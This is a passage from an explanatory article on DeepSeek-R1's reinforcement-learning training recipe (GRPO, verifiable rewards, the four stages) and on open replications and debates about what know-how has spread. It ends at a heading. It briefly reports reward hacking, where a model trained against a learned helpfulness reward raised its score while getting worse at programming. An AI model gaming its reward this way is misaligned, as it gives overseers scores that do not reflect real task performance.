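# Open replication of reinforcement-learning recipes for reasoning models and agents after DeepSeek-R1

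## How a reasoning model is trained, and what DeepSeek disclosed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, often several thousand words long, before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish the training method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model of similar strength called R1. It posted the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained network) for anyone to download, along with a paper outlining how it trained the model by reinforcement learning. It did not release the training code or the data.

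Academics, non-profits and small companies began rebuilding the method within weeks. They started with mathematics and programming problems, then moved on to agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine or a command line over many steps. People disagree about whether outsiders now have the working knowledge needed to train capable agents, or a simplified method that works mainly because strong models were already free to download. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the method works and which parts of it DeepSeek published.

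### From text predictor to reasoning model

Training starts with a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it responds to a question by continuing the text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

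Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example questions with good answers written by people or another model, then adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.

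The RL that shaped the first chatbots scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. R1's reasoning training instead used verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the code for a programming problem against tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The check ignores the reasoning, so training reinforces any text that tends to come before correct answers, whether or not a human would have written it that way.

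DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this part of the training because of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. DeepSeek saw this problem when it trained against a reward model for helpfulness. The score kept rising over several hundred steps while the model got worse at competitive programming.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), eleven months before R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek had also used GRPO on its two general models before R1, by its own account in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

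GRPO is a variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and uses less memory. Both algorithms need a baseline, because a score of 1 means little without knowing what score to expect on that problem. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, an additional network that estimates from a partial answer how well the attempt will turn out. The value model takes a lot of memory because it is usually about as large as the model being trained, and its estimates are hard to get right when the model being trained may reverse itself halfway through an answer. GRPO replaces the value model by having the model attempt the same problem several times and using the average score as the baseline.

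One round goes like this:

1. Take a question $q$ and sample a group of $G$ attempts, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, from the current model. Keep a record of how probable the model made each attempt. This frozen snapshot is $\pi_{old}$, the "old policy" (policy is the RL word for the model in training).
2. Score each attempt, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean, $\bar{r}$, and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma_r$:

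$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with positive advantages become likelier and attempts with negative advantages less likely, within limits.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, including wasted steps in a correct solution and sound steps in a failed one. The hope is that, over millions of attempts, useful steps appear more often in the correct ones.

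The size of the push depends on how rare success is:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard problem gets a strong push, and so does a lone failure on an easy one. (Even this small formula leaves something open. There are two common definitions of the standard deviation, one dividing by the number of attempts and one by that number less one. The second gives +1.62 and −0.54 in the example above. NumPy and PyTorch, two standard Python libraries, use different ones by default.)

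If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, as in the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero for every attempt. The denominator is zero too, so programmers either add a tiny constant to it, which makes every advantage zero, or skip the group. Either way, the model learns nothing from the problem, although generating the attempts took just as long.

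So GRPO can only learn from problems that the model sometimes solves. If the model gets a problem right once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 (the number that Shao and colleagues used) has about a 47% chance. A problem that the model never solves provides no learning signal at any group size. This is why the quality of the base model matters so much, and why people who run this kind of training work so hard to choose problems of the right difficulty.

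### The objective

Step 4 hides the actual mathematics. The training software adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to maximize the following quantity, averaged over questions and sampled groups. This is the form in the paper that came with R1, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

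The ratio $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when it was sampled. It starts at 1 and becomes 1.5 if the update makes the attempt 50% more likely. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage creates the basic incentive to raise the ratio when the advantage is positive and lower it when the advantage is negative.

The clip function keeps this from going too far because of one batch. It limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the illustrative value in Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If one of the correct attempts above, with advantage +1.73, has reached a ratio of 1.5, its unclipped score is 2.60 and its clipped score is $1.2 \times 1.73 = 2.08$. The formula uses the smaller score, so raising the ratio further would not increase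 the score above 2.08.

For wrong attempts it works differently. With advantage −0.58 and a ratio that has fallen to 0.5, the smaller score is the clipped one, about −0.46, and the push stops there as well. But if the ratio of a wrong attempt has somehow gone *up* to 1.5, the smaller score is the unclipped one, −0.87, and the push back down continues at full strength. (Raschka's pseudo-code takes the larger of the two scores when the advantage is negative, which would switch off that correction. The published formula takes the smaller in every case.)

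Clipping only has an effect when the software makes several updates from one batch of attempts. Shao and colleagues made a single update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 at each update and clipping had no effect. In a later run on a smaller model, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 portions, with an update after each, so the snapshot was out of date from the second portion on.

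The last term, $\beta D_{KL}$, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually the model as it stood at the start of the stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. DeepSeek estimates it as

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

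This estimate is zero where the two models assign the same probability and positive everywhere else. If the model in training makes something twice as probable as the reference does, the estimate is $0.5 + 0.69 - 1 \approx 0.19$. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. In a group where all the advantages are zero, the penalty is the only term left, so such a group still pulls the model slightly back towards the reference.

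In the 2024 version of the formula, Shao and colleagues compute the ratio separately for each token and average over the length of the attempt, whereas the version above, from *DeepSeek-R1*, has one ratio for the whole attempt. Someone rebuilding R1 from the paper has to choose which version to program. Outsiders later proposed corrections to the averaging.

GRPO probably contributed little to R1's success beyond the computing resources it saved. DeepSeek later compared it with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model and a standard set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but nearly as well once DeepSeek had tuned that setting. The 2024 results also suggest that GRPO was not the main cause. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but far smaller than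 those achieved a year later with essentially the same algorithm. The rest of the recipe had changed by then. The 2024 run began from a fine-tuned model much smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base, scored attempts with a learned reward model, and cut every attempt off at 1,024 tokens.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on the base model alone

DeepSeek trained two models. To make the first, R1-Zero, it applied RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and deliberately left out any instruction to reflect, double-check or use a particular strategy. The model received an accuracy reward, and a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the tags.

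DeepSeek tracked progress using the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. According to the January 2025 paper, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% before RL to 71.0% after it. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one, the score was 86.7%. OpenAI's September 2024 version of o1 scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures.

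R1-Zero's reported score depends on the version of the paper. DeepSeek published a revised version in *Nature* in September 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark and R1 scored 79.8%. The R1 score matches the AIME score in the January paper, so the benchmark is presumably the same, which would make R1-Zero's score about seven points higher than in January. A replication that "matches R1-Zero" could be matching either the January score or the revised one.

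The attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though the reward had no term for length. DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output and found five to seven times as many by the end as at the start. The January paper highlights an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version of the model interrupts its own algebra to start again. A single transcript does not show whether RL created that behaviour or made an existing one more frequent. DeepSeek later wrote that the pre-training text contained so much mathematics and code that the base model could already generate plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from, which points towards the second explanation.

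R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, possibly because most of the base model's training text was Chinese or English.

### R1: four stages

The second model, R1, was DeepSeek's answer to those faults, and its training alternates between imitation and RL.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand long worked solutions. Many of these began as R1-Zero output. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, had a language model rewrite more of them to match, and had people check the results.
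2. **Reasoning RL.** This repeated the R1-Zero training from the new starting point, with one extra reward for the share of words in the right language. DeepSeek found that this reward cost a little accuracy and kept it anyway because people preferred the output.
3. **Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** DeepSeek had the stage-two model answer a large set of problems many times over, threw away the wrong and unreadable answers, and kept about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again on the combined 800,000.
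4. **RL for all purposes.** A last round mixed verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

In stage three, DeepSeek started again from the base model instead of continuing from the stage-two model, which it used to generate training data. Much of what the stage-two model had learned through RL therefore reached the final R1 through imitation of that data.

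R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 in the January paper, against 79.2% for OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. The best evidence for what each training stage contributed is a later table of results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. R1-Zero solved 17.1% of the hard problems, and the successive checkpoints of R1 solved 23.2%, 30.4%, 33.2% and finally 34.4%. Most of the improvement on these problems therefore came from the cold start and the reasoning RL, while the final round of RL added about a point.

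DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained the Qwen base model of the same size with RL, as it had done for R1-Zero, the model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps. DeepSeek concluded that distilling a strong reasoning model into a small one was cheaper and worked better than training the small one with RL, but that going beyond the current frontier might still take larger base models and more RL.

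### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

In January, DeepSeek released more than was usual at the time. It published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models under the MIT licence, which let others build on them and train new models on their outputs. The paper gave the GRPO formula, the kinds of reward and the order of the stages. It also briefly described two approaches that had failed, rewarding individual reasoning steps and using the kind of tree search found in game-playing programs.

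The gaps were also plain to people who wanted to repeat the work. Lambert described them the next day in his Interconnects newsletter post, *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). DeepSeek had left out the training problems, which he called "absolutely crucial", and any description of the software that coordinates generating answers, checking them and updating the model. DeepSeek wrote that it added the rewards together, but Lambert pointed out that this was not much help without their sizes. It also left out the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ and the number of attempts per question.

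The September 2025 version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), added a good deal of detail, mostly in a supplement of more than seventy pages.

| | January 2025 paper | September 2025 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero, six distilled models | The same |
| Algorithm | GRPO formula | Formula, with a comparison against PPO |
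| RL settings | Not given | Given for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen run |
| RL problems | Broad categories | Counts and descriptions by type; a data sample |
| Fine-tuning data | Totals (600,000 and 200,000) | Breakdown by subject, example answers, prompts |
| Training software | Not described | Described; code not released |
| Cost | Not given | 147,000 GPU hours, put at $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus tens of thousands of general prompts for the last stage. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably. For the Qwen run, it used 32 questions per step with 16 attempts each, a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt and a $\beta$ of 0.001. It replaced the reference model every 400 steps. In 10,000 steps, the run generated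 about five million attempts.

Two other disclosures bear on whether the method works with other base models. DeepSeek had first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their answers grew longer and more repetitive without meaningful improvement on AIME. It saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and it advised other researchers to start with big enough models. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the web pages in its pre-training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its abilities from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose.

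DeepSeek reported an RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B to address the suspicion that RL only brings out reasoning already present in a base model's training data. Alibaba had released this mathematics model in August 2024, before o1's release. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that RL can work without o1-style transcripts in the pre-training data. The result is somewhat at odds with the failed 7-billion-parameter runs. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen model had much more mathematical training before RL, which again suggests that the choice of base model is important.

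DeepSeek estimates the training cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800 chips. This covers 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. The R1-Zero figure is consistent with its run of about 198 hours on 512 chips. The total includes only the runs that succeeded. It excludes salaries, failed approaches, the cost of training the base model, and preparatory experiments that the supplement says were run on a smaller model using other chips. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, put the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million H800 hours, which is nineteen times the R1 total and would cost about $5.6 million at the same rate. For an outsider who downloads a base model, the $294,000 figure is the relevant one, but it covers only one run by people who already know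 which settings work.

### Degrees of openness and of replication

"Open source" is a poor description of R1, because a developer can release several things separately and DeepSeek released only some of them. Open weights let anyone run the model, fine-tune it and train other models on its output, but they don't show how to make it. A published method is a written account of the training, which may be detailed or sketchy. Open code is the training software and its settings, which resolve ambiguities in the written account, such as which standard deviation or ratio is meant. Open data means the training problems, their reference answers and the fine-tuning examples.

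Open environments are a further step, and they matter mainly for agents. An environment consists of a task, the files, tools and software the model works with, and the check that scores the result. For a mathematics question, this is just a line of text and an answer to compare with, so open data is nearly enough. Each of DeepSeek's bug-fixing tasks, by contrast, came from a real software project on GitHub and consisted of a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of tests. To train on one, a developer needs a copy of the project that runs, not just the problem description. As tasks grow to include many turns of tool use, setting up the environment becomes a larger share of the work.

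On that scale, R1 has open weights and a published method, which DeepSeek described in outline in January 2025 and in fair detail by September. DeepSeek lists code for running the finished model (inference code) among its releases, but no training code. It released a sample of the data and kept the environments in-house.

"Replication" also covers different achievements. The easiest is to rerun someone else's code on their data and get about the same score. This confirms that the release is complete and the result was not a fluke, but people can do it without understanding why the settings were chosen. Rebuilding a result from only its description is harder, because the team must write its own software, collect its own problems and find by trial whatever the description omits. DeepSeek released no training code, so every reproduction of R1 had to be of this second kind, at least until the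 first teams published their own code for others to rerun.

The availability of R1 itself complicates replication. Lambert noted at the time that the easiest way to get cold-start data was to generate it with R1. A team that does so and then runs RL has reproduced only part of the pipeline, and its final score does not separate the effect of R1's data from the effect of the team's own RL.

Researchers can also apply the method to a different base model or a new kind of task. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that others were trying to do this, both to improve existing models and to move beyond mathematics and code (Gibney, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, September 2025). Success is the best sign that know-how has spread, because there is no published number to aim at and no guarantee that the old settings still work. Failure is harder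 to interpret. The base model may be too weak to produce the occasional success that GRPO needs, the check may be easy to cheat, or the software may have a bug, and all of these can produce the same flat line on a training chart.

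## Three views of what has spread

People disagree about what outsiders have gained since R1. Some say the know-how has spread, some say only a simplified recipe has, and some say what spread was mainly the base models.

### The know-how view

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Other groups got the reasoning method working from DeepSeek's incomplete account, quickly and on small budgets.
2. Small groups now train agents too, and they release everything another group would need to repeat the work.
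3. A group that can rebuild a method from a partial description, and then extend it to new kinds of task, understands the method.
4. So the know-how itself has spread.

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, supports the first premise. In Gibney's article, he responded to the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. He couldn't rule that out, but other labs' replication attempts suggested to him that the recipe was good enough without those outputs. He said the evidence was fairly clear that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning", and that R1 had "kick-started a revolution". He was speaking in September 2025 about reasoning, not agents.

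For agents, the most enthusiastic holder of this view is Tim Dettmers, who worked on coding agents at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and also runs a university lab. In a January blog post on a coding agent named SERA, Dettmers (2026) writes, "Any lab with a few GPUs can now do coding agent research." He compares the usual way of training such agents, with large teams and RL systems running on hundreds of GPUs, to an industrial kitchen, which he says "is nice, but it is not required". His own team began with five researchers and 32 GPUs, and its baseline cost $500 to run and beat the best earlier open-source method.

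SERA trained its coding agent with supervised fine-tuning, though, not RL. To generate the training data, the team picked a random function in working code and told an existing open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it. Often there was no bug, but the model found something to improve. The team then generated a bug report from that change, had the model start again from the report, and compared the two sets of edits instead of running tests. So SERA supports the claim that a small group can train a coding agent, but it provides little evidence about whether a small group can do agentic RL, in which a model takes many steps with tools before anything scores it.

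In September, *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) extended the argument to universities. Dettmers rejects the idea that the future of research belongs to "whoever has the most GPUs". He says the work takes resources and expertise, but a couple of GPUs or a MacBook can be enough hardware, and good software can make up for a lack of expertise by hiding the technical details from the user. This differs slightly from claiming that expertise has spread, since users of such software can do the work without it.

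*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, fits the argument more closely. The team used RL to train agents that work through a command line, and released the code, the trained models and 13,565 training tasks. They call this a "simple, reproducible open RL recipe". Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. That was more than much larger open models from earlier work, and more than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model from Anthropic. Training usually took a day or two on eight servers.

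### The simplified-recipe view

Nathan Lambert is one of the co-authors of *Tmax*, and he is also the clearest exponent of the simplified-recipe view. He and Finbarr Timbers had worked together on post-training at Ai2. In summer 2026, with Lambert recently gone and Timbers on his last day, they compared open recipes with those of the leading developers in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Their argument, put in order, is this:

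1. Post-training at the leading developers has grown into a long process. Several of them now train a number of specialist models and then merge these into one.
2. Every part of that process needs people, computing and data, and someone has to coordinate them. In Lambert's words, "you really are wrangling an org chart".
3. A small group cannot staff or supply such a process, so it chooses a recipe that it can run.
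4. The simpler recipe produces good models, but it has a lower ceiling and does not carry over well to agents.
5. So what outsiders have is a simplified method, and their success with it does not show that they could run the full one.

Their main example is their own work on Olmo 3, a reasoning model that Ai2 released in November 2025. Its recipe had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL with verifiable rewards. Lambert says that even this was "pushing against the limits of AI2's organizational capacity". The team added reasoning to a recipe it already had instead of rebuilding R1's pipeline. Lambert thinks this is easier but leaves less room for later improvement. He calls the result "a fork in the road", where a group can get a strong model by doing something very simple instead of what the frontier labs do. Timbers calls R1's own four-stage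 pipeline an "industrial process".

Lambert argues that a recipe of this kind is "hard to rebuild from scratch", and that even a fully documented one is hard for outsiders to modify and study. Secrecy plays only a small part in this argument, and he credits Chinese developers with sharing very fine technical detail. Published details can also conflict. Timbers mentions one developer who lowers the randomness of its model's sampling during training and another who raises it, and each recommends its own approach. Academic labs also can't afford to buy much training data.

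Both men qualify this view. Timbers thinks getting from R1 to Olmo 3 in about nine months was "not bad", and that a group that already has RL software can easily program the new merging step. Lambert is not sure DeepSeek's approach would have been useful for models as small as Olmo 3. If it would not have been, Ai2's recipe was a sensible choice for models of that size as well as a concession to limited staff.

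Yichuan Wang's *Opportunities in the Open-Source Agentic RL Landscape* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the software side. Wang writes that recipes for single domains "exist in fragments", but that no open project yet covers the whole path from a base model to a better one and gives repeatable results in several domains. The popular training framework verl is difficult to adapt to new agent software. Another framework, Slime, is solid but comes without data or recipes. But Wang presents these gaps as opportunities, which suggests that they reflect unfinished engineering more than a permanent limit on small groups.

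### The base-model view

This view comes from research into what RL does to a language model. The researchers who hold it mostly don't discuss the spread of know-how, so the last two steps here are an extension of their argument:

1. RL makes some of a model's existing attempts more likely. It learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves.
2. Given enough attempts, a base model solves nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version can solve.
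3. The ability was therefore present before RL, and pre-training put it there.
4. Outsiders usually start from a base model that a large company trained and gave away.
5. So what has spread is mainly the base models, along with a fairly easy way of drawing out what they can do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for the first three steps in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They write that the reasoning abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Their evidence uses pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If a base model gets a problem right 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. If RL raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 points while pass@256 rises by only about 8. A large gain in pass@1,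 the usual measure, can therefore come with a small gain in the range of problems the model can solve at all. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions once $k$ was large enough.

Later papers make this point with varying strength. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, describing all post-training as "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". *Select and Improve* (2026) reports only that, in its experiments, "we do not observe novel patterns emerging through reinforcement learning". According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short RL runs mainly elicit latent ability, while sustained ones can add modest gains in reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly states that RL "mostly sharpens reasoning paths that the base model already has", but that prolonged RL can expand them.

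*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes an opposing view. It accepts that pass@k is the right test and that standard RL has no good way to learn from problems beyond the model's reach, but argues that RL with a curriculum can overcome this limit.

Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike RL, can give a model new reasoning patterns, because these come from the teacher. They tested models that answer in a single turn, and they suggest that RL might produce new abilities when a model interacts with an environment over many turns. Their results therefore leave open whether RL can give agents new abilities.

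On the fourth step, Lambert's October lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists the open-weight models that have mattered most for research. The three latest entries, going back to September 2024, are all from Alibaba's Qwen family. The lecture lists fully open models separately, and the most recent is Ai2's Olmo 3.

### Where the views part

*Tmax* is a good example of how one result can fit all three views. Someone who thinks the know-how has spread can point out that Ivison and colleagues released everything, and that the recipe worked on several model families, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Someone who credits the base model can reply that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model already solved 20.5% of a later version of the benchmark before any of this training, against 29.6% after it. That person might add that roughly 40% of the groups of attempts contained no success, and so taught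 the model nothing. And someone who thinks the recipe is a simplified one can note that the team trained a single kind of agent, and used closed models from Google and OpenAI to write the tasks and repair faulty checks. (Tasks written by the model in training also produced strong gains, though not the best ones.)

Part of the disagreement is about the yardstick. Dettmers compares small labs with what small labs could do before, and says outright that a 32-billion-parameter model won't match the frontier for now. Lambert and Timbers compare them with the frontier. Those two positions can both be right on the facts. But the three views do lead to different expectations on five questions:

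| Question | Know-how view | Simplified-recipe view | Base-model view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the reasoning results reproduce? | Yes, for unrelated teams working from written descriptions | Yes for the simple recipe, rarely for the whole pipeline | Yes on strong base models, poorly on others |
| What does the base model contribute? | A starting point; good training improves many families | A lot, but developers with equal base models still end up far apart | Nearly all of the ability |
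| Do agent recipes work for others? | Yes, including on new tasks and models | Within one domain; they break down when a team combines several | Only where the base model sometimes succeeds already |
| Who has the tasks and computing? | Small labs can make or rent enough | Leading developers, with a widening lead | Mainly a question of who can afford pre-training |
| Has the frontier method moved on? | Yes, but outsiders catch up within months | Yes, to a form that needs many teams | Perhaps, but better base models matter more |

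Another successful reproduction on a Qwen model would do little to distinguish the three views, because all of them predict it. Results from other model families are more informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which even random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score, while Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. The explanation is still disputed, but a team that works only with Qwen could train with a faulty reward and still publish an improvement.

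The question about the base model is partly one of terminology. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making behaviour a model can already reach more likely from expanding what it can reach. For agents, the first can matter a great deal. If a task takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it completes the task about 4% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 55% of the time. The agent has gone from nearly useless to fairly useful without learning any new step. One could therefore accept all of Yue and colleagues' findings and still think that knowing how to do the training is valuable.

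For agent recipes, the best evidence would be a team unconnected to the original one getting similar gains, preferably with a different harness (the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back). Wang's claim is useful here because a single good project could refute it.

A shortage of resources is harder to separate from a shortage of knowledge, since small labs tend to have both. If outsiders lacked only money and computing power, a well-funded newcomer should be able to adopt the full frontier recipe at once. Lambert and Timbers discuss one such case, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026. Its team chose what Lambert and Timbers call a conservative recipe, closer to R1 than to the newest methods, which Lambert attributes to the difficulty of getting a new team started. This fits the simplified-recipe view, although one company's choice is weak evidence.

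How long outsiders take to follow the frontier matters more than whether it has moved on. A steady lag of nine months would fit the know-how view quite well, but a lag that grows with each new method would count against it. Merging specialist models is the current test. When Lambert and Timbers spoke, people at Ai2 were discussing how to implement merging, but Ai2 had not yet scaled its recipe that far.

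## How outsiders reproduced and corrected the reasoning method in 2025

DeepSeek's January paper reported several scores that outsiders could try to match. R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024, but its base model had 671 billion parameters, more than most groups could train. For comparison, DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B, a model about a twentieth of that size that anyone could download. Its score of 47.0% was a more practical target. Groups with little hardware could also try to rebuild the distilled models, since they could use R1 to generate the training examples.

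*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce R1's reasoning method. In its tables of RL projects, only DeepSeek's own entries start from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Outsiders worked with smaller models, and none of the projects below rebuilt all four stages of R1's training.

### From a number puzzle to competition mathematics

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had put the code for *TinyZero* online by 24 January, four days after R1's release. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (6 ÷ 2) × (3 + 5) makes 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 6. A program can check that an answer is in the right format, uses each number once and equals the target. The example script needs two GPUs, and The Independent put the cost at under $30 in *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown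 game*.

The researchers claimed much less than that headline suggests. Jiayi Pan, the Berkeley PhD student who led the work, wrote that they had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game, and it just works". A 3-billion-parameter model had learned to solve one type of puzzle through RL. This was useful evidence that the basic loop was easy to build, but it did not show that the method would work on hard mathematics.

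For SimpleRL-Reason, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) moved to real mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model with extra mathematical pre-training, on 8,000 problems, and the trained model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported 16.7% for the same base model before RL. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model went from 5 correct answers to 11.

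Hugging Face's Open-R1 project tried to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models. The team took 220,000 mathematics problems, had R1 write two to four solutions to each, and checked most of the answers with Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on this data, scored 90.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 36.7% on the harder AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 92.8% and 55.5%.

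Other groups closed that gap with larger models. Qwen2.5-32B trained on AM, a data set of 1.4 million examples, scored 72.7% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's own distilled version. Light-R1 reached 73.0% with about 76,000 examples and a second round of training on a few thousand harder ones, though it started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model rather than the base model. LIMO reached 57.1% with 817 examples. Distillation can clearly be reproduced, but R1 generated most of the worked solutions in these data sets, so the results depend on DeepSeek having released R1. The test scores are also in some doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports described properly removing test problems from the training data, and the Light-R1 team had found parts of MATH500 in several public data sets, including Open-R1's.

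DeepScaleR combined the two approaches by applying GRPO to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using about 40,000 contest problems. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, passing o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. This is good evidence that RL can improve a model further after distillation, but it is a weak replication of R1-Zero because the starting model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs.

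### Matching DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run

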